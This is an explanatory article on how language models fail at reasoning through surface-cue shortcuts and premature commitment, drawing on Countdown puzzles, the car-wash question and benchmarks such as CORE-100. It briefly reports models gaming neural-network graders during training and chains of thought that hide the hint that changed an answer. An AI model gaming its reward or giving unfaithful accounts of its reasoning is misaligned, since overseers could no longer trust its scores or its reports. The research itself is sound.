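# Heuristic shortcuts and premature convergence in language-model reasoning

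## How a language model works through a problem

A language model, the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can fail at a reasoning problem by taking a heuristic shortcut or by converging prematurely. It takes a heuristic shortcut when it applies a simple surface rule that usually gives the right result, instead of working through the relations that determine the answer. It converges prematurely when it settles on an answer before doing the reasoning that should decide it. In both cases, the text can sound as confident as a correct solution. These failures matter most on structured tasks, where the answer depends on how the parts of the problem relate to each other and the solver has to respect every constraint or step.

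### A structured task

Arithmetic puzzles of the "Countdown" type, named after a British television game, are a small example. In the game's numbers round, contestants receive six numbers and try to reach a target between 101 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once (Alliot, 2015, *(The Final) Countdown*). Researchers often give language models a stricter version, in which the solver must use every number exactly once. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle in which the solver must reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524. One solution is (467 + 524) − 55.

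To check that solution, we confirm that the expression uses only the given numbers, uses each of them once, and equals 936 (467 + 524 = 991, and 991 − 55 = 936). The expression 467 + 469 also equals 936 but fails the first check, because 469 is not one of the given numbers. With three numbers there are at most 108 ways to proceed (three pairs to start from, six ways to combine a pair when order counts, then six ways to bring in the third number), and a computer can try them all in an instant. With six numbers, this upper limit exceeds 20 million. Anyone working without a computer has to choose which ways to try, and rules of thumb help with that choice.

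A tempting shortcut here is to add the two largest numbers and subtract the remaining one whenever the target is well above each of them. This solves the puzzle, because (467 + 524) − 55 = 936. If the target changes to 1046, the puzzle looks much the same, since the numbers are unchanged and the target is still 55 away from 991, the sum of the two largest. But the rule still produces 936, while the correct answer is 467 + 524 + 55. Structural analysis, which here means checking whether the target is above or below 991, solves both puzzles. Both methods give the same answer to the first puzzle, so nobody could tell from that answer alone which one was used.

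### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few characters. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. Everything the model has written therefore affects what it writes next. If it wrongly writes 467 + 524 = 981, the following steps start from 981 unless it writes a correction.

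The probabilities initially come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that several researchers trace reasoning failures partly to this objective, because it favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. This is a plausible source of shortcuts, but pretraining text also contains much worked mathematics, and predicting that well requires something better than a rule of thumb.

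A language model generates each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that has to answer the 936 puzzle at once must write the first number of its expression before the text contains any sums, so it has to do any searching within those layers. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify this fixed depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. Theoretical work they review shows that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, a network of fixed depth cannot solve large enough versions of some problems whose steps depend on one another. One example is deciding whether any path connects two points in a graph of arbitrary size.

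A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, loosens this limit. The text works as an external memory because the model can write 467 + 524 = 991 and then read 991 back as input. Each token it writes also gives it another pass through all the layers. A survey by Pan and colleagues reviews evidence for both effects. Researchers have found components inside models that retrieve the latest interim result and carry it into the next step. In other experiments, models solved complex reasoning tasks after writing only rows of dots instead of reasoning, which suggests that the extra computation can help regardless of the text's content. If meaningless text can accompany a correct calculation, a chain of thought need not be a faithful record of how the model got its answer. The survey also describes cases in which a hint changed a model's answer but the written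 reasoning never mentioned the hint.

One analysis in the survey, covering 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found that writing out the reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. The gains were often negligible for questions that depend on knowledge or common sense.

*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) reproduces a chain of thought in which a model solves a Countdown puzzle, making 53 from 59, 92, 24 and 62. The model tries a few subtractions, then computes 92 − 62 = 30 and 30 + 24 = 54. This is one too high, and the model also writes that 59 is still left over. It drops the attempt but keeps the 30, and finds 59 − 30 + 24 = 53. Then it checks that each of the four numbers appears once. A less careful solver might have stopped at 54, or bent the rules to get from 54 to 53.

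*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes the output of a model only 40 steps into its training on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28, the model lists candidates such as 53 − 12 − 3 and 64 − 12 − 30, although neither 3 nor 30 is among the given numbers. It then takes up 53 − 12 − 3 as the simplest option, even though that equals 38 and leaves 64 and 28 unused. A valid answer is (12 + 28) − (64 − 53). The output looks like a methodical search because it numbers the options and gives a reason for the choice, but it ignores the puzzle's constraints.

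### Several answers to one question

The software usually samples each token, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities, rather than always picking the most probable one. Often, a setting called temperature first raises or lowers the chance of drawing less probable tokens. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ at an early token and end in different answers.

Whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets and how many of them must succeed. Suppose a model gets a certain puzzle right on 90% of tries and the tries are independent. In four tries, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once but only about a 66% chance of succeeding every time. Researchers write pass@1 for accuracy on a single try and pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k tries. They can also sample many answers and keep the most common one, a method called self-consistency.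 This removes scattered errors but not errors the model makes on most tries, and a shortcut that fits the surface of the question is likely to cause the second kind.

### Training on outcomes

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For the 936 puzzle, a short program could assign this reward by reading the expression, checking the numbers, and computing the value.

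In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described this kind of training in detail. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A rule-based check rewarded each answer for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The training method then scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 keep to the format, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

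Single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew longer without it being told to write more. It also began to re-examine its steps, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Allowing longer answers seems to have helped, since both accuracy and length jumped when the developers doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

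However, a single score covers the whole answer, including the steps that led to it. A careful derivation of (467 + 524) − 55 gets the same reward as a rule of thumb that happens to work, and a sound chain of thought with one slip at the end gets as little as nonsense. Gai and colleagues object that outcome rewards "improve answers without examining how they were reached", and they connect such training with models that commit to an answer early. The obvious alternative is to grade each step, but the labels for that are expensive and scarce. A further reason DeepSeek-AI avoided neural networks as graders in this phase is that models in large-scale training tend to find ways to score well with such graders without getting better at the task. Checking only the final answer is crude, but it is much harder to get a wrong answer past that check.

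### Famous theorems and easy questions

By late 2026 models had gone far beyond school competitions. In November Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that the community around Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs line by line, had announced full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Days later, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, on the same day, of a conjecture that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

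Strong models still fail some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and in every family they could produce a right answer within four tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. So the models mostly have the ability but do not use it reliably. The figure is low partly because the test was built only from starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

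Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that test, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much wider gap between models and people on purely visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96.1%. A model that miscounts loops may have reasoned correctly about a picture it misread. Other failures involve no pictures. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of the seven models favoured walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

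Part of the contrast between proofs and everyday questions comes from what counts as success. A model needs only one correct proof, because a proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts before anybody sees them. A person who asks an everyday question normally gets one answer, and no checker has tested it. This difference explains why a model can solve hard problems and still get easy ones wrong, but not why it gets a particular easy question wrong.

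A wrong answer alone is poor evidence of what caused the error. Suppose a model answers the 1046 puzzle with (467 + 524) − 55. It may never have learned to add three-digit numbers reliably. It may have chosen the right plan but slipped and written a minus for a plus. It may have taken a shortcut, subtracting the leftover number because that usually works. Or it may have settled on the expression at the outset and written the rest of its reasoning to fit. The expression is the same in all four cases, and perhaps so is the confident sentence that follows it. Telling the cases apart takes tests that change one thing at a time, such as asking for the sum alone, repeating the question, changing the target number, or stopping the model halfway and making it answer. Song and colleagues describe research on reasoning failures as moving in this direction, from simple questions that expose a glaring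 error to larger, systematic evaluations that test how general the error is.

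## What a heuristic shortcut is and how to test for one

A heuristic shortcut is a rule that leads from a surface feature of a problem, the cue, to an answer. An error counts as a shortcut error if three conditions hold:

1. The cue usually predicts the right answer.
2. When the cue and the structure disagree, the model's answer follows the cue.
3. When a tester changes the structure but keeps the cue, the answer barely moves.

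The first condition explains why a model would learn the rule, and the second describes the error. The third matters most in practice because a single wrong answer can have several causes, as with the 1046 puzzle.

Such rules were a known problem before today's chatbots. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set of sentence pairs on which the rules fail. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many cases together as "shortcut learning", including image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them.

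### Errors that look the same

An error that comes from ignorance is not evidence of a shortcut, so a tester has to check separately whether the model knows the relevant facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models to compare pairs of rivers, cities, mountains and other things on ten numerical attributes, such as river length, and separately asked the same models for the numbers. Ranking each pair by the model's own numbers gave substantially more right answers than asking the model to compare the two directly, so the models often got a comparison wrong even though they knew enough to answer correctly.

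Three cues influenced the models' choices: the order in which the question named the two things, how famous each was, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". Fame and size often go together (people have heard of Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain), so a model that picks the more famous item can look as if it is comparing the numbers. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a subset of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. Order had the strongest effect. One of the smallest models was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model chose more often.

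A memorised answer is harder to distinguish from a shortcut, because it too may stay the same when the structure changes. Testing on new material separates them, because a shortcut carries over to any problem with the same cue, while a memorised answer is tied to a question the model has seen. Lehmann and colleagues drew their pairs at random, and most of those comparisons appear nowhere on the web.

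Calculation slips are easier to recognise. They are not biased towards the cue's answer and tend to vary when the tester repeats the question, whereas shortcut errors cluster on one answer. For example, a model that writes 467 + 524 = 981 may well write the correct answer, 991, on the next try.

A sensible rule of thumb becomes a shortcut when it determines the answer even though the solver has everything needed to work it out. Someone with only a vague idea of two cities' populations does well to guess that the more famous one is larger. The largest models in the study by Lehmann and colleagues behaved a little like this. They relied more on their own numbers when the two values were far apart, and fell back on the cues when their numbers were unreliable. The smallest models followed the cues even when they had good numbers.

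### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The question fits the definition well. The cue, a short distance, is usually a good reason to walk, but the structure of this problem requires driving because the car has to be at the car wash. Answering correctly takes no arithmetic or special knowledge.

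In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich, working for the AI company Opper, asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash. On a single try, 42 of them wrongly chose walking. When each model answered ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Ignorance is unlikely to explain all of these errors. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

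These results show models following the cue when it conflicts with the structure, but not what happens when the structure changes and the cue stays the same. The revised version of *The Model Says Walk* tests this on seven open-weight models. Its score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus the logarithm of the probability of "drive", measured before the model writes anything. A positive score favours walking, and a score of +2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to a car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should matter for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, so a model that took the car into account would give the car wash trip the same negative score at every distance.

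None of the seven did. Their preference for walking to the car wash weakened gradually with distance, much as it did for coffee, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Changing the goal from coffee to a car wash lowered the score by between 2.0 and 10.1 on average, which in most cases was too little to change the answer at short distances. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, had the largest drop, but its score started at +26.7 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, and it still preferred walking to the car wash at every tested distance below a kilometre. At the 100 metres of the test question, six of the seven models favoured walking for both errands. Their answers therefore meet the third condition, even though their underlying scores changed considerably.

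The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. But its curve had the same shape as the others, and its drop of 2.5 was almost the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B (2.4), which got all six phrasings wrong. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, GPT-OSS-120B scored only +0.9 and Qwen3.5-27B scored +6.1, so a drop of about the same size switched only GPT-OSS-120B to driving. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking at 10 and 50 metres and driving from 100 metres. The tyre question is a poor test of whether to drive, because one might reasonably refuse to drive on a flat, but the answer still shouldn't depend on whether the shop is 50 or 100 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, which also asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B got the car-wash question right once in ten tries.

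The first version of the paper reported that changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal. The revised version treats such ratios only as a rough ranking, because they depend heavily on how the text is changed. Replacing "100 m" with "100 km", and the car wash with buying a coffee, gives ratios from 4.2 to 38.2 across the seven models. The large effect of distance here is unsurprising, since 100 km is an extreme change. Replacing both phrases with vaguer ones gives ratios from 0.5 to 18.7, where a ratio below 1 means that the goal mattered more than the distance.

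Other cues misled the models less often. The researchers asked six of the models to choose between a business that could provide the service needed and a cheaper one that could not, and varied the cheaper one's price. Five chose the right business at every price. When asked how to get a heavy purchase home, four of the six made the right choice at every distance. Even in these cases, the models' preferences mostly varied with the price or distance, but the constraint affected them enough to determine the answer.

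### Why a correct answer is not enough

GPT-OSS-120B gave six right answers, but they showed little sign of being based on the car's location. Two models from the search company Perplexity, Sonar and Sonar Pro, were right on their first try in Wunderlich's test for an odder reason. The reason given in both answers was that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving. On ten further tries, Sonar produced the same argument every time but concluded that one should walk.

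A model may also answer correctly without noticing the constraint, simply because it tends to choose the option that takes more trouble. If every question in a test has a hidden constraint, a model with this habit gets full marks.

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), from *The Model Says Walk*, shows how common this may be. Its 500 prompts combine cues such as nearness, speed and low price with unstated constraints, such as an object having to be present or a shop having to be open. Most scenarios also have a rewrite without the constraint. In one rewrite, the person is collecting a gift card from the car wash instead of washing a car, so walking is fine. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy with the constraint and 73.9% without it. Under a stricter measure, which required all ten tries to be right, 12 of the 14 did worse without the constraint. However, the rewrites differ from the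 originals by ten words on average, so something other than the constraint may explain part of the drop.

Paired scoring puts a number on the problem. Let pA be the share of tries in which a model picks the constraint-respecting option when the constraint is active, and pR the share in which it picks that same option when the constraint has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

The balanced score is (1 + S)/2. This is the average accuracy on the two versions, since the accuracy without the constraint is 1 − pR. A third number gives the direction of the errors. Over-activation is pR, the rate at which the model applies a constraint that is not there. Under-activation is 1 − pA, the rate at which it misses one that is. Half the difference between them is the bias:

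bias = (over-activation − under-activation)/2

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, which gives a selectivity of 0, a balanced score of 0.5 and a bias of +0.5. A model that always answers "walk" has the same selectivity and balanced score, but its bias is −0.5. Choosing by coin toss also gives a selectivity of 0 and a balanced score of 0.5, with a bias of 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a more realistic case, with pA = 1.00 and pR = 0.18. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It never misses a constraint, so its bias is (0.18 − 0)/2 = 0.09. On a test made up only of constraint-active questions, it would score a perfect 1.00. The bias is the amount by which such a test overstates the balanced score, here 1.00 − 0.91 = 0.09.

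### CORE-100

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios built to fix the weaknesses of HOB's pairs. The two versions of each scenario differ in a single fact and by at most two words in length, and the change has to reverse which action people prefer. Five raters judged each version, and at least four had to agree. No rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers dropped 41 of the 141 candidate scenarios, one of them because its constraint was debatable (household bleach can be used to chlorinate a pool).

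Each scenario has two further versions. One states the constraint explicitly, and the other adds an irrelevant clause of similar length to check whether extra text alone affects the answer. In July 2026, ten models each answered all 400 prompts seven times, choosing between two options.

| | pA (constraint active) | pR (constraint removed) | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
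| *Human raters* | *0.965* | *0.098* | *0.867* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

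All ten models in the table have a positive bias, so a test with only constraint-active questions would overstate their performance. It would also rank them differently than selectivity does. Claude Opus 4.6 is first on such questions but fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth to second.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and its lead of 0.009 is less than one scenario in a hundred. The human score is probably a little too high because the same ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep, so a new group of people might score lower.

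For each of the five kinds of constraint, the models applied a constraint that was absent 19% to 28% of the time. They missed constraints mainly in one kind, where an object has to be at the destination, as in the car wash puzzle. When a constraint of this kind applied, the models picked the right option in 73% of tries, compared with 92% or more for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of tries and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors. The original puzzle therefore exposed a real weakness, but it doesn't test for the opposite error of applying an absent constraint.

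Stating the constraint explicitly helped the models that had been missing it. It raised accuracy by 0.16 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.12 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause. The irrelevant clause alone made almost no difference to accuracy.

### Prompts that seemed to help

If a model overlooks a constraint, an obvious remedy is to tell it to look for one. *The Model Says Walk* cites Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), in which a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car-wash question from 30% to 85%, with 20 runs per condition. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the structured prompt alone produced the correct answer in all 100 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20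 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Both studies used a single question whose answer is always "drive", so they could not detect whether a prompt just made models say "drive" more often.

HOB found mixed support for a similar remedy, telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering. GPT-5.4 got all ten tries right on 74.8% of the prompts, up from 65.8%, and improved both on prompts with a constraint and on prompts without one. Llama 4 Scout rose from 51.2% to 57.8% overall, but only because its accuracy on prompts without a constraint rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts with a constraint, which the remedy was meant for, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

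On CORE-100 most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers tried three prompts on four models: thinking step by step, listing the necessary conditions, and breaking the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, a 0.041 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity from breaking down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. For GPT-5.4, listing the conditions left pA almost unchanged and raised pR by 0.049, so the model found more constraints where there were none. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and the researchers could not say which difference explains why GPT-5.4's gain on HOB did not reappear. They tested only one wording of each prompt on four models, so a better prompt might still help.

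A fourth prompt asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still work. This clearly hurt one model, DeepSeek R1, whose selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began to answer as if the constraint nearly always applied.

Grading errors can make this effect appear when it isn't there. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge and gave it the scenario's original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to constraint-removed questions as wrong. Without that information, it agreed with the direct reading of the chosen options in all 480 cases. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reported much greater harm from similar prompts. It relied on a single language model as judge, on a differently scored set of scenarios, so a similar flaw may have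 inflated its figures.

### Two objections

People use such rules too. Wunderlich's test included a survey in which 10,000 people chose between two answers to the car-wash question, and 71.5% chose "drive". The other 28.5% made the same mistake as the models, and only seven of the 53 models did better than the people. Other animals can use them too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

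This is a good argument against treating shortcuts as proof that a model cannot reason, since nobody concludes that about the people who said "walk". The definition still applies, because it describes a pattern of answers regardless of who produces it. Human performance also varies. The raters for CORE-100, who had training and written instructions, chose the right option in 96.5% of their ratings when a constraint applied.

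The second objection is that a model's answers don't show how it computed them. A distance curve describes how a model's output depends on its input, and different processes could produce the same curve. The objection is correct, and Li and colleagues give an example. They studied Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, which were each right about 76% of the time when a constraint applied. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the prompt contained an active constraint. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B. They then recorded the activity at one layer while the model read a prompt that stated the constraint, and copied it into a run on the prompt that left the constraint unstated.

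In Qwen3-14B, the transplant raised the log-probability advantage of the right answer from 1.40 to 7.78. In GPT-OSS-20B, the advantage hardly changed (−0.07). Li and colleagues conclude that both models contain the information but don't pass it on to the decision. The transplant supports this fairly well for Qwen3-14B, where the information clearly can affect the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence comes mainly from the probe, and a probe may succeed by detecting differences in wording between the two versions of a prompt. The transplant also involved only one layer, so a wider one might have worked in GPT-OSS-20B too. Determining what either model computes would require finer evidence, down to individual neurons.

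## Where wording misleads models on language, logic and probability problems

The car-wash question doesn't state the fact that decides its answer. Researchers have found similar errors on problems that state everything needed to solve them. The misleading cue may be what things usually do, a sentence's grammatical structure, or a puzzle's resemblance to a famous one.

### Nested sentences

In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another. Putting a third clause inside the inner one gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". To understand this sentence, a reader has to pair nouns and verbs from the inside out: the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. But a reader who knows that dogs chase cats can guess part of this without following the grammar.

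Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote sentences in which matching each noun to its usual verb gives the wrong answer. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the mailman seats the waiter, and the waiter delivers the mail. The researchers gave each noun a verb that suits the next noun, and gave the last noun a verb that suits the first. They compared these sentences with plausible ones at six levels of nesting, with 30 sentences of each kind per level. They wrote 9,720 questions about the sentences, such as "What did the waiter do?"

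Without extended reasoning, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% on sentences with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% on sentences with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the average gap grew to more than nine points at six. This pattern is consistent with models relying on familiar associations when they fail to track a sentence's structure.

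The effect appeared mostly in the simplest questions, which ask who did what. On these, Claude's gap grew from 4 points at the first level to 38 at the sixth. On the medium and hard questions, the gap stayed below nine points, and Claude sometimes did better on the implausible sentences. The paper's main figure for Claude, a median gap of 26.8 points, is hard to reconcile with these results.

Plausibility may not explain the whole gap either. The implausible sentences often use verbs followed by a preposition, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". A plausible sentence at the same level, "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", is easier to divide into clauses regardless of what the reader knows about the world.

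On one type of question, about the consequence of something's involvement, the models did better with implausible sentences than with plausible ones (20.4% against 14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that familiar associations distracted the models from the actual chain of events. Ambiguity in the question may partly explain such low scores. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer about the dog's involvement is "none", but "it barked" seems reasonable too.

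The researchers also tested 24 volunteers on up to four levels of nesting. On plausible sentences, the volunteers scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as nesting increased. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, so it depends heavily on which sentence they got. The test is too small to show whether people rely on plausibility differently from models.

### Invented words

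If models depend on familiar associations, they should do worse on problems with invented words. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested this with logic problems in plain English and in a vocabulary borrowed from Lewis Carroll. "A human chased a donkey that chased it" became "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it". Models had to pick which of six conclusions, if any, must follow from a few premises.

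Ten models averaged 83.0% in English and 84.4% with the invented words, so they could evidently follow "every", "no" and "if" without relying on the meanings of the nouns and verbs.

This null result can be reconciled with the results on nested sentences. The English problems involved donkeys, monkeys and humans chasing and kicking one another, and common knowledge gives little reason to prefer one conclusion to another. Replacing the words therefore removed associations that hadn't favoured any answer, whereas the associations in the nested sentences favoured a wrong one. So models can solve problems without familiar meanings and still go wrong when those meanings conflict with the structure.

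*LogicSkills* did expose a different weakness, in constructing countermodels. A countermodel shows that a conclusion doesn't follow by describing a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Take the argument "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; so Zindle is a rath." One countermodel is a world with two uffish things, Zindle and one other, where only the other is a rath. GPT-4o scored 86.3% at judging which conclusions follow but only 10.0% at constructing countermodels.

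GPT-4o may therefore reach many of its correct judgements without considering the situations that would test them. However, constructing a countermodel is also harder than making a judgement, because one arrangement has to satisfy every premise at once. Across all models, 72.9% of failed countermodels were complete descriptions but not valid countermodels, typically because they made a premise false.

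### Sentence patterns tied to topics

Models can also learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, using a different sequence of parts of speech for each kind of relation. They then changed the words but kept the sequence, or put a pair into another topic's sequence.

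With the original sequence, the largest model gave the trained answer 93% of the time, whether synonyms or antonyms replaced the key words. With another topic's sequence, those rates fell to 42% for synonyms and 56% for antonyms. Changing the sequence therefore reduced trained answers far more than reversing the sentence's meaning did. Larger models were affected too. With the exact training wording, switching to another topic's sequence lowered the three models' scores by 51, 41 and 54 points, from smallest to largest.

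Zewe's MIT News article illustrates the problem with the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" and might lead a model to answer "France". But when random words filled the right pattern, the three models gave the trained answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the antonyms are much better evidence that the pattern can outweigh the meaning.

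The researchers deliberately made the link between pattern and topic perfect, so this experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but not how often ordinary training produces one. To look for such links in existing models, Shaib and colleagues took prompt templates from a public training collection. On one task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% on reworded versions of familiar templates and 36% on those of unfamiliar ones.

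That comparison has a weakness. For each item, the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that struggles with a template for any reason will probably struggle with a rewording of it too, so some drop would appear even without a link between pattern and topic. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on the collection.

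### Famous puzzles in a new story

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) compared language models' accuracy on 50 standard probability exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 problems on which intuition tends to mislead. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without extended reasoning, and ran each problem four times. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, many of which need only elementary probability. The best performer, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning, reached 84% on the counterintuitive set.

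Some of these problems were famous puzzles rewritten with a new story but the same probabilities. The models solved nearly all the originals, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the rewritten versions.

Recognising a famous puzzle therefore seems to help a good deal, though the experiment doesn't show exactly how much. Stronger models sometimes recognised the puzzles despite the new stories, which would shrink the drop, and the new stories may be harder to follow than the originals, which would enlarge it.

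Recognizing a problem can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that has no car behind it and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

In the version by Avena and colleagues, there are two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular "golden" sheep that a billionaire will pay to get back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens, at random, one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. There were three equally likely first choices:

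- **The golden sheep.** The host can only show the ordinary sheep, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- **The car.** Both sheep remain, and the host shows the ordinary one half the time, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- **The ordinary sheep.** The host cannot show it, so this case contributes 0.

The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the right decision is to stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the answer to the famous puzzle. This problem kept the doors, the host and the offer from that puzzle but changed its structure.

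### Wrong arguments in the prompt

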